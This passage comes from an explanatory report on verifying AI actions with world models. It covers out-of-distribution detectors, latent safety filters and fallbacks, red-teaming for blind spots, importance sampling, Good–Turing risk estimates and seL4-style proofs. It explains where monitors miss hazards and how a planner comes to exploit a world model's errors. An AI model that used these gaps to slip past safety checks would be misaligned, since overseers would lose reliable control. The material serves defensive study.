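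The hardest premise to defend is that the right rule is the same in both settings. For SeqRejectron, this means the expert would choose the same action in the same situation, even if the world then responded differently. That is plausible for a driver in a new city, but less so for an official facing a technology nobody has dealt with before. In a world model, the rule maps an action to its consequences, so the premise excludes dynamics shift. After such a shift, the rules that fit the old data can all agree on the same wrong answers, as the members of an ensemble can, and Rejectron will then not abstain on any of them.

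Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, calculate what a changed rule costs. They take the single rule in the class with the lowest combined error in the two settings. If the learner may refuse a share r of familiar cases, their bound on errors in use is, apart from a term that shrinks with more data,

λ_use + (λ_familiar + e)/r,

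where the λ terms are that rule's error rates in the two settings and e is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves on familiar cases. If λ_familiar and e are both 0.1% and r is 5%, the second part comes to 4%. Developers can estimate e from the old data, but they can estimate λ_use only with outcomes from the new conditions.

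## Detecting inputs outside the validated domain

The abstention methods with provable guarantees require a batch of new cases before any can be rejected. A robot or heating controller has to check each input as it arrives, usually by comparing it only with familiar data. Engineers build systems for this from four parts: a declared operating domain, a score for how unusual an input is, a threshold, and a fallback that takes over when the score exceeds the threshold.

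The declared domain is a written list of the conditions in which the system may run. Makers of driverless cars call it the operational design domain, and they might limit a car to freeways, where driving is easier than in a city. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that the car must recognise when it has left the freeway, and its makers need evidence that it can. Zou (2026) writes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the system must also work out what a detected change means for safety. Fog, for example, might only require the car to slow down.

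The makers of the heating controller might declare it valid for outdoor temperatures from −15 to 20 °C with the windows closed. A thermometer can check the temperature, but the house has no window sensors, and the makers didn't think to list the fuel line. Developers add a score to catch what the list leaves out. The score typically measures how far an input's features (the numbers a network computes from it) are from those of logged cases, or how densely logged cases cover the region around them.

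### What familiar data cannot teach

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a program trained only on familiar inputs can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if some method's error approaches the lowest possible for its class of rules as the amount of familiar data grows. The error includes both accepting unfamiliar inputs and rejecting familiar ones, and the rate of approach must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

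If every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable for any class of rules that offers a real choice, because the two distributions can overlap. Familiar data don't show what share of future inputs will be unfamiliar, so one rule has to be nearly the best whatever that share is. Suppose that both a normal boiler and a faulty one can produce a water temperature of 55 °C. The best rule accepts 55 °C if almost all future readings are normal and rejects it if almost all are faulty, but the learner has to choose a rule without knowing which is the case.

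Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee that a method can learn to tell them apart either. Fang and colleagues prove this for many classes of rules, including typical neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove it without restricting the rules, even for a method that may collect as much data as each case requires. The log contains finitely many readings, and unfamiliar inputs could come from any gap between them. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an average error below α(1 − α). For α = 10%, that is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a system that accepts every input.

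A system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if they always differ from familiar ones by more than a known distance. Suppose every boiler fault moves the water temperature more than 3 °C away from any normal value. If the controller accepts only readings within 3 °C of a logged normal one, it will never accept a faulty reading, but it will refuse some normal readings where the log has gaps. If normal readings span 60 °C, they fill 20 strips of 3 °C, and one logged reading covers its whole strip. After the controller logs n independent normal readings, the share of normal readings that fall in strips with no logged reading is on average at most 20/(2.718n), or 0.7% for n = 1,000. With ten such measurements instead of one, there are 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) cells to cover, and the same bound requires hundreds of billions of times as much data.

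Garov and Chaudhuri also get positive results without a known gap, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and one of their distributions is smooth enough not to concentrate in tiny regions. Fang and colleagues consider the case where only finitely many familiar distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule is nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might accompany them.

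All these conditions concern inputs that nobody has seen yet. A boiler engineer may know how faults behave, but nobody knows how far a new social reaction will lie from the old ones in a network's features. For a world model of society, these guarantees therefore depend on a premise that nobody can check. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a further weakness of feature scores. These scores measure whether an input has unusual features, not whether it comes from different conditions, and the network may give familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar features.

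### A robot with a detector, a threshold and a fallback

A latent safety filter uses a world model's latent state to check a robot's proposed actions, and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures to avoid.

Seo and colleagues' detector is an ensemble of five or ten networks that predict the next latent state. Its score is the networks' disagreement, adjusted for the noise each network predicts. They set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to familiar recordings that were not used in training. In their simulated block task, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps in another familiar recording will exceed the threshold. This guarantee covers false alarms but does not limit how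 many unfamiliar steps the detector misses, because the calibration data included no unfamiliar examples.

The fallback is a policy trained inside the world model to avoid known failures and steps that score above the threshold. The filter accepts the robot's own action only if the world model predicts that the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. Seo and colleagues also describe a rule that makes the robot halt and ask for human help if even the fallback's action scores above the threshold.

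In the block task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 random starts, the results were:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with plain ensemble spread as the score | 54% | 18% | 28% |

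The plain spread led to slightly fewer failures, but the robot finished far less often. With the better score, the filter still overrode 38% of the robot's actions.

Seo and colleagues then tested the method with a real robot arm and a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed. It collapsed again in 82% of them with a filter for known failures only, and in 8% with the full filter. This is good evidence that the method works on hardware, though a test made up entirely of failures can't show how often the filter would interrupt a run that was going well. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers the detector but not the whole system.

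### Hidden changes and harmless ones

Dynamics can change without changing the system's observations. Ensemble disagreement fell on the slippery floor described earlier, and the score that Seo and colleagues use stayed low when another group made a simulated car travel faster than in its training data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a filter trained on expected outcomes, which protected a robot only on some surfaces. A filter trained to allow for several plausible outcomes kept more runs safe on every surface.

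Conversely, an input can look strange when nothing relevant has changed. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block, the score stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. Much larger visual changes made the robot halt. A detector that compared raw images might have stopped the robot when only the block's colour changed.

Ideally, the features would leave out colour and keep everything that affects safety, but a network trained only to predict may also discard information about hazards. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) put a block, visible to the camera, in a simulated maze through which a planner steers a ball. They set each filter's threshold to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions on average. They then tested each filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position,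 so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

A filter that used the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. It still met its overall target, accepting 1.8% of hazards, because walls caused most hazards. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused and refused 30% of safe actions. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs, accepted 2.9% of the block's hazards and refused 16% of safe actions. Those labels recorded collisions with the block, so this remedy works only for hazards developers already know about.

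### Comparing each prediction with what follows

If the residual, the difference between a prediction and what then happened, is large, the world model is wrong, however familiar the input looks. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. They use adaptive conformal inference to turn recent residuals into a radius. Their filter then searches for the least safe state within that radius of the next prediction and switches to a fallback if that state is too dangerous. A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching states that make no physical sense.

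Cao and Bansal tested the new filter on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded successes and failures with four filters, including the one by Seo and colleagues. When something jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and Seo and colleagues' filter both rescued many of the failing runs. When the world model received its camera images ten steps late, the new filter rescued twice as many as the next best. In one run they examined closely, the residual was high throughout, while the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold.

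Cao and Bansal also prove a loose bound on how often the residual exceeds the radius. With the settings of the tomato test, there is at least a 75% chance that the fraction of steps where this happens is at most 0.45 + 17/T, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 170 steps, that limit is 55%. The proof assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can violate this assumption. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

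Residuals can miss problems too. If the encoder discards the block, it is missing from both the predicted and the observed latent state, so it doesn't show up in the residual. Residuals can also rise when nothing has gone wrong, as when the tomato bounced while the arm was picking up the dustpan.

The main limitation of monitoring residuals, as with other kinds of monitoring, is that a residual can be calculated only after the step has been taken. The method therefore suits actions that people can reverse, or that begin with small steps whose effects show up quickly, such as a payment made in a hundred instalments.

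### Whether it is safe to stop

A refusal also has consequences. If the heating controller's fallback is to switch the boiler off, a refusal at −25 °C will freeze the pipes. Keeping the boiler at a fixed medium setting would be better, but somebody has to check that this setting provides enough heat.

For a car, stopping at the roadside is usually safe, though not everywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency responders. A surgical robot can't safely stop once it has opened an artery. Operators restarting a power grid after a blackout have to keep supply and demand in balance as they reconnect each part, so a controller that stops after connecting customers but before connecting enough generators could cause a second blackout. Even shutting down a nuclear reactor can be a complex operation that needs experts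 as well as automatic systems. Nuclear plants therefore usually have an intermediate system designed to bring a running plant back within safe limits, so that shutdowns are rarer.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a system's safety case needs separate arguments for the runtime checks and for the remedial action, since either can introduce new hazards. Mootz and colleagues give an example of such an argument. They call a state recoverable if the fallback, started there, avoids failure for a fixed number of steps and brings the system to a set of states where it stays safe indefinitely. If the system is deterministic, using the fallback in a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state. Refusing a proposed action and using the fallback instead is then safe, and only accepting a hazardous action can put the system at risk.

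In the maze, the fallback was to brake, and in all 2,500 runs that Mootz and colleagues checked, the ball stopped and touched nothing afterwards. The risk from accepted actions still adds up. About 17% of actions in their data were hazardous, so a filter that accepts 2% of hazardous actions lets a hazard through in up to 0.34% of all actions. Over 60 actions, the bound on the total risk is about 20%. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave extending the bound to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

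Surgeons and grid operators can apply the same idea by planning a procedure so that every stage has a safe way to stop, and by checking this before they begin. The check has to cover the unfamiliar conditions in which the fallback will be needed, which is difficult when the fallback is learned. Seo and colleagues use a fallback that depends on the world model whose predictions have become doubtful. In simulations by Cao and Bansal, their filter often drove a robot arm into unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover, and the arm stalled. Halting and calling a person helps only if stopping is safe and the person knows what to do. If an AI has run a country's payments for years, the people who used to run them may be gone.

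### The cost of false alarms

Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is outside the validated domain, and a detector catches 99% of these but also flags 5% of familiar actions. In a million actions, it raises 99 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones. Only about 1 alarm in 500 is correct, so people who have to respond to every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

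Researchers often grade detectors by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, and the detector in this example could have one above 0.97. Another measure, the AUPRC, takes into account what share of the alarms are correct. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as particularly informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

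Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the filter to miss more unsafe states. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. At the calibrated threshold, the filter classified 7% of safe states as unsafe and 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 changed these rates to 1% and 56%.

False alarms also determine how safe the fallback has to be. Suppose an unfamiliar action causes harm one time in ten. The 99 correct alarms then prevent about ten harms, but the system uses its fallback 50,094 times. If the fallback causes equally serious harm more than once in about 5,000 uses, the detector makes the system more dangerous. By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 uses without harm to show with 95% confidence that the fallback is safe enough. Testers could run these uses in familiar conditions, where nearly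 all the false alarms occur, but they would have little evidence about the unfamiliar conditions that the fallback is meant for.

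## Red-teaming a world model's blind spots

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for cases in which a model fails. Developers can do it before the system is in use, without waiting for an unfamiliar situation to set off a detector. When a world model checks an AI's actions, the most important cases are those where it predicts a safe outcome but the real outcome would be harmful. The opposite error is less serious, because the verifier only blocks a plan that would have been fine.

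### Asking people what is missing

One way to find gaps is to ask people who know the subject. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) describes several levels at which a team can do this. At level 2, the team lists what could happen within its current model. At level 3, it challenges the model's assumptions, and at level 4, it uses what it has learned to improve the model. The purpose is to find safety-critical things the model leaves out.

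For the heating controller, a level 2 discussion would produce combinations of cold nights and low boiler settings, which the world model already covers. At level 3, a heating engineer might ask whether fuel always reaches the boiler, and discover that the fuel line freezes at −15 °C. No computer search of the simulator could find that fault, because the simulator has no fuel line. But the result depends on who takes part, and a long list of missing causes doesn't show how many others the participants missed.

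### Searching by computer

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews automated searches for failures in systems such as cars and aircraft. A search program varies disturbances, which are events outside the system's control, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping into the road. It may look for any disturbance that causes a failure or the most likely one, or estimate the probability of failure.

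If failures are rare, trying disturbances at random wastes most of the runs. The program therefore guides its search with a score of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Some algorithms optimise a whole sequence of disturbances at once, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Others build the sequence step by step, which usually requires access to the simulator's state.

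Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures. At each step, a program chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure gets the highest total. Suppose the pipes in a house freeze either after three independent cold nights in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after one power cut with a probability of 1 in 200. The totals are 3 × ln(0.1) = −6.9 and ln(0.005) = −5.3, so the search selects the power cut.

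Testers normally use such a search to find faults in a controller, and they assume the simulator is correct. To find faults in a world model, they need a second source of outcomes, and they search for plans where the two disagree. If the world model predicts 9 °C for a plan and a more detailed simulator predicts 3 °C, then, provided the simulator is right, they have found a plan that the verifier would wrongly approve.

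### Failures that robot world models predict as successes

Testers can check a robot world model's predictions by carrying out the same actions in a physics simulator or on a real robot arm. Several studies from 2026 found that the models predict success far too often.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this optimism bias and define it as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success. They took recordings of successful robot tasks and altered the actions in six ways that commonly cause failure, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. They found optimism bias across the 12 model configurations they tested. Realistic video was a poor sign that a model followed the actions, and larger models weren't reliably better at following them. Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to robot recordings, which consist mostly of successes. If a robot reaching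 for a cup nearly always ends up holding it, a model can fit the data well while making little use of the action.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of alteration but carried out every altered sequence. On one set of simulated tasks, 484 sequences failed and 1,196 succeeded. A released world model gave values above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues counted as predictions of success, to 79% of the failures and only 70% of the successes. It gave a random success a higher value than a random failure 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance.

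On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.7% of successes as failures. A red team that reports only missed failures can therefore make a model that always predicts failure look good.

Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on failures and successes they had found in the first set of tasks. On test cases of the same kinds, the share of failures rated as successes fell from 80% to between 30 and 43%, depending on the training run. In the run with the lowest share, the model ranked a success above a failure 74% of the time, though it also rated more successes as failures than before (38% instead of 31%). With a real robot arm, the number of failures predicted as successes fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. The improvement carried over only partly to tasks whose failures were not in the training data. On three sets of such tasks,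 the share of comparisons in which the model ranked a success above a failure rose from 52 to 63%, from 47 to 59% and from 48 to 49%. Training on the failures a red team finds is therefore worthwhile, but it may do little to correct failures the team hasn't found.

Comparing whole policies shows a similar bias. *GroundedDream* (2026) describes a test that ran successive versions of a robot policy in several world models and in a simulator, from the same starting conditions. Two of the world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made strong and weak versions look more alike than they were. A third, which the developers had aligned more closely with the simulator's physics, matched the simulator's results much more closely.

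### The planner as an unintended red team

A planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted result also selects for errors that make a plan seem better than it is. Suppose the heating controller compares 1,000 plans, all of which would actually leave the coldest room at 4 °C, low enough to put the pipes at risk. The world model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 °C. Although the model is unbiased across all the plans, the one the controller carries out will have a predicted temperature of about 7.2 °C, or about 8.9 °C if the controller compares a million plans.

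In extreme cases of what the survey *World Models* (2026) calls model exploitation, an agent finds actions that earn unrealistically high rewards in the model but fail in the real environment. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a model predicting a successful grasp while the real robot fails. They argue that training a policy on such predictions rewards it for exploiting the model's errors instead of making real progress. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that the planner's search also determines which of those errors matter.

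Developers can use this by running the planner against the world model, carrying out the plans it rates highest somewhere safe, and correcting the model where reality differs. Jiang and colleagues trained a world model on 1,500 recordings from an initial robot policy and improved the policy inside the model. They then corrected the model with 1,000 recordings from the improved policy. In a simulator that stood in for reality, average task success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. A method that used the same number of recordings but kept its world model fixed reached 50.9%. Jiang and colleagues also changed the model's design and started many predictions near critical moments, so the extra recordings explain only part of the gain.

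*HaWMPO* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a separate model scores how reliable each predicted run is and training takes that score into account. This helps only as long as the planner doesn't learn to exploit the scoring model's errors too.

A planner is also a limited red team, because it finds only errors that improve its score. For example, a planner rewarded for warm rooms will find where the world model overestimates warmth. It may never find a ventilation fault that the model omits, because that fault does not affect the reward.

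### What a failed search shows

One confirmed failure proves that a model is flawed, but a search that finds none proves much less. If testers draw cases at random from the conditions of use and see no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Testers are more likely to find a failure if they choose cases to expose one, but finding none then gives no such bound, as with the engineers' search of the heating log.

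Testers could instead try to cover the whole space of possible cases. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly a set of tests fills that space. With ten disturbances at ten levels each, testing every combination takes ten billion runs. Even then, testers can infer what happens between the levels only if outcomes change smoothly, and they learn nothing about any disturbance they left out.

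A search can also be too weak. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to estimate the risk that an attacker finds a flaw the tester missed. The estimate holds only if the attacker has resources similar to or less than the tester's and tools that are no more efficient. Developers of advanced AI can't easily meet this condition. A deployed planner may examine far more plans than the red team did, and the next version of the AI may search better than any tool the red team had.

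### Importance sampling for rare failures

Testers can make rare failures common in their tests and correct for it afterwards. In importance sampling, they draw cases from a distribution q that favours failures, and weight each failure by its probability under the real distribution p divided by its probability under q. The estimated failure probability from N cases is

(1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the sum includes only the cases that failed.

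Suppose 1 night in 1,000 is colder than −20 °C. On a fifth of those nights, the world model predicts that the pipes will be safe but a detailed simulator shows them freezing. Such errors then occur on 1 night in 5,000, so 1,000 random nights would probably contain none. The testers instead make half of their 1,000 nights this cold and see about 100 errors. They weight each error by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so they estimate the error rate as 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The standard error is about 0.00002. Random sampling would need about 555,000 nights to be as precise.

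The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, and a single case would then give the exact failure probability. However, as Corso and colleagues point out, constructing this q requires already knowing that probability.

This method assumes that the testers know p, that q can produce every kind of failure, and that the simulator is right. If q never opens a window, the estimate leaves out every failure caused by open windows, and its standard error doesn't reflect the omission. Kinds of failure that q produces too rarely are almost as dangerous. Suppose the world model also misses a fault that freezes the pipes on 1 in 2,000 ordinary nights. The test includes only about 500 ordinary nights, so it has a 78% chance of missing this fault entirely. The testers would then report a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 with a small standard error, although the true rate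 is 1 in 1,400. Very large weights are a warning sign, but here the large weight appears only if the fault occurs during the test.

When its premises hold, importance sampling can support a guarantee about failures in the simulator. It requires p, the probability of each scenario, which developers of aircraft or driverless cars can estimate from records of traffic and weather. Nobody has such a p for how a society will react to a new AI, and a result based on a guess at p is only as reliable as the guess.

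### Good–Turing estimates of undiscovered failures

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares fuzzing to a biologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is an individual, and each distinct behaviour of the program is a species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find.

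The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input shows a new behaviour is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. To see why, imagine that one of the n inputs, chosen at random, had come last. It would have been a discovery only if no other input showed the same behaviour, and that is true of f₁ of them.

Böhme tested an image-processing library in this way and counted the different paths that inputs took through its code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, no input had crashed the program, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next input would produce a new behaviour was therefore 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After a day, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. A first crash would count as a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general.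 Böhme therefore uses the estimate as an upper limit on the risk that the next input reveals a vulnerability.

The estimate assumes that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by keeping inputs that reached new code and generating more like them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, because the search gets better at finding errors over time.

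The estimate can also be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a part of a program for the first time and executes about a thousand new blocks of code. If testers count blocks as the behaviours, 1,021 of them have occurred exactly once, so f₁/n is 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such block. Three of the hundred runs do, so the estimate is 3%. In their tests on real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth as large.

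Testers could apply the idea to a world model by treating each cause of error as a species. Suppose they draw 2,000 plans at random, compare the model's predictions with a simulator's, and sort the disagreements by cause. If six causes occur exactly once, the probability that the next plan reveals a new cause is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. This doesn't measure how much harm a new cause would do.

The estimate also applies only to plans drawn the same way as the tested ones, and a planner that searches for errors doesn't draw plans that way. If the testers have seen no errors, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, but this doesn't prove that the model is safe. World models also lack a good equivalent of code paths. A rare bug in ordinary software often has its own piece of code, so rarely used code is a clue to it. But a neural network typically performs much the same operations for every input,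 whether its prediction is right or wrong.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A small test can miss failures that appear in real use, because real use involves many more cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how bad the worst cases will be in a deployment up to a thousand times larger than the test. It measures each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to that query shows an unwanted behaviour, rather than checking a single answer. Even if every answer in the test was harmless, some queries will have a higher p than others.

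They convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls roughly in a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test. If its slope is a and its intercept is b, the score Q that one query in n exceeds satisfies

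ln(1/n) = aQ + b.

Suppose the fitted line gives p = 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and p = 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor of two thirds, as it did from 6 to 4. The exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 (p = 0.2%) and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 (p = 1.7%). A behaviour that looked negligible in a test of 1,000 queries could then plausibly appear in use.

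A behaviour that is rare on any single query can also become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on language models from 2024, for behaviours such as giving harmful information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast behaviour in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In other tests, where the models chose between two actions, the forecast probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average.

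The forecasts hold only if queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, but people trying to misuse a model adapt their queries. The ten worst cases in the test must also show how more extreme cases behave. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual feature that always triggers the behaviour, while all the others follow the straight line. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including such a query, and without one the line does not reflect the feature. A deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of including at least one. The extrapolation comes with no stated probability of being wrong, but it is still far more useful than a report that the test found nothing.

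Jones and colleagues compare their method with optimised searches, which can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by searching in the wrong place. The two methods fail in different ways, so developers have reason to use both. For a world model, testers could run a simulator many times from each situation and measure how often harm follows a prediction of safety. They could then extrapolate from the situations where that happens most often. As with the other methods, this depends on a simulator they can trust.

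### The missing oracle

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a result is correct. A crash is a convenient oracle because testers can recognize it without knowing what the program should have done. But a tool that detects memory errors will miss a program that runs normally and gives the wrong answer. Lee and Böhme call exact measurement of the remaining risk a chicken-and-egg problem, since it would require knowing which inputs trigger the unknown bugs. Checking the estimators is similarly difficult. Nobody knows how much of a real program a fuzzer can reach, so in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test estimates of this on artificial programs where the right answer is known.

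Carrying out a robot's action shows whether it succeeds, and judgement can be a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues assume that their altered actions should fail. They had people make 16,704 judgements about 906 generated videos, and used these to validate AI judges, which then graded the larger set of models. The judges can decide whether a video shows success, but they can't establish what the action would have done. When Xu and colleagues carried out similarly altered action sequences, 71% still succeeded. This suggests that labelling actions as failures without trying them would be unreliable. It doesn't show that Yang and colleagues' labels are often wrong, because Xu and colleagues' set included mild alterations.

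Testers can also use a world model as the oracle. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a system that edits hazards into scenes, generates video of what a robot would be likely to do there, and looks for unsafe behaviour without running the robot. Engineers can check the predicted dangers on a real robot, so a false alarm does little harm, but they have no such check on dangers the video model misses. If it missed failures as often as the first model that Xu and colleagues tested, it would show about four in five of them as successes.

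A red team can't carry out a dangerous action in an open society to see what happens, so for unprecedented events it must rely on expert judgement or another model. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates. Language models from different companies share many errors, so a second one may rate the same dangerous plan as safe for the same reason. Historical cases have real outcomes, but they involve different technologies, and the model may have learned those outcomes in training.

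Testers can find some errors without knowing the correct answers by comparing a model's predictions. If a world model gives a policy a 1% chance of causing a bank run, but a 20% chance when the same policy is worded differently, at least one figure is wrong. Both could be wrong even if they matched.

Suggestions of missing causes are also useful before anyone can confirm them. If an economist suggests that customers might all move their savings on the advice of the same AI, the developers can add this behaviour to the list of possible behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The verifier then has to allow for it, without anyone having to test it on a real banking system.

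## Closed sandboxes where the environment can be fully specified

A closed sandbox is a bounded environment whose builders intend to specify all its states, rules and outside connections. If the specification is complete, it is itself the world model, and nobody needs a forecasting record to show that it is accurate. Developers can examine every state an agent could bring about, prove that none is harmful, or run the agent as often as they like and count the failures. Because people wrote the rules, a red team searching a world model for blind spots can reliably find out what a dangerous action would have caused, which it can seldom do elsewhere. A simulator that learned its rules from data also offers unlimited samples, but its rules are predictions that somebody still has to validate.

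### A bank with 33 states

Suppose an AI agent handles payments for a toy bank that starts with ten coins in its reserve. The specification requires that the reserve never fall below five. Only three kinds of event can happen. The agent can request a payment of one coin, which the bank accepts if the reserve holds at least six coins and fewer than two payments are waiting. The bank can settle a waiting payment, which takes a coin out of the reserve. A customer can deposit a coin, which adds it to the reserve. A state consists of the number of coins in the reserve (0 to 10) and the number of waiting payments (0 to 2), so there are 11 × 3 = 33 states.

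A program can check the specification by starting from ten coins and no waiting payments. It lists every state reachable in one event, then in two, and so on until no new states appear. It finds 18 states, and in one of them the reserve holds only four coins. The shortest route there takes 12 events. The agent requests four payments and the bank settles them, which leaves six coins. The agent then requests two more before the bank settles either, and the bank accepts both because the reserve still holds six.

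The bank can remove the flaw by subtracting the waiting payments before it checks the reserve. The same search then finds 15 reachable states, all with at least five coins.

Searching every state soon becomes impossible as a system grows. Twenty accounts, each with 0 to 99 coins and up to two waiting payments, have 300²⁰ states, or about 3.5 × 10⁴⁹. A proof can cover them all without listing them. Write r for the coins in a reserve and p for its waiting payments. At the start, r − p is 10. A repayment raises r − p, a settlement lowers r and p equally and leaves the difference unchanged, and the corrected bank refuses any request that would take the difference below 5. So r − p is always at least 5, and since p is never negative, r is also at least 5, whether the reserve starts with ten coins or a million.

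If the developers can neither search all the states nor find a proof, they can test the agent by running it many times. At a millisecond per run, three million runs take 50 minutes. If none of them fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about one in a million with 95% confidence. The rule's premises are easy to satisfy here because each run starts afresh and the program can read the reserve directly. But the bound applies only to the agent and the mix of customer behaviour tested. An agent that never makes two requests in a row would pass in the flawed bank, and a faster version of it might find the flaw on its first day. The search and the proof cover every order of events, so their results hold even for an agent that is looking for a flaw.

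If only these three kinds of event can happen, the probability that the corrected bank's reserve falls below five coins is zero. This follows from the rules alone, but it holds for a real bank that runs on them only if no other kind of event can happen there. The guarantee doesn't cover a faulty computer, a thief with the administrator's password, or customers who all want their money back on the same day.

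### What people have proved about seL4

The strongest real example is the software seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system, which gives each program its memory and controls which programs can communicate. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C code took two person-years to design and write. Proving the code correct took another 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof, and the team spent nine more person-years on the tools.

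seL4's developers have proved that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. For some types of processor, they have also proved that the machine code does the same as the C code. Further proofs cover security. A program running on the kernel can't change another's data without permission, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its secrets through the channels that the proof models. These results depend on setting the system up correctly, so the developers also verified a program that does this from a written description of who may access what. Not every version of the kernel has all of these proofs.

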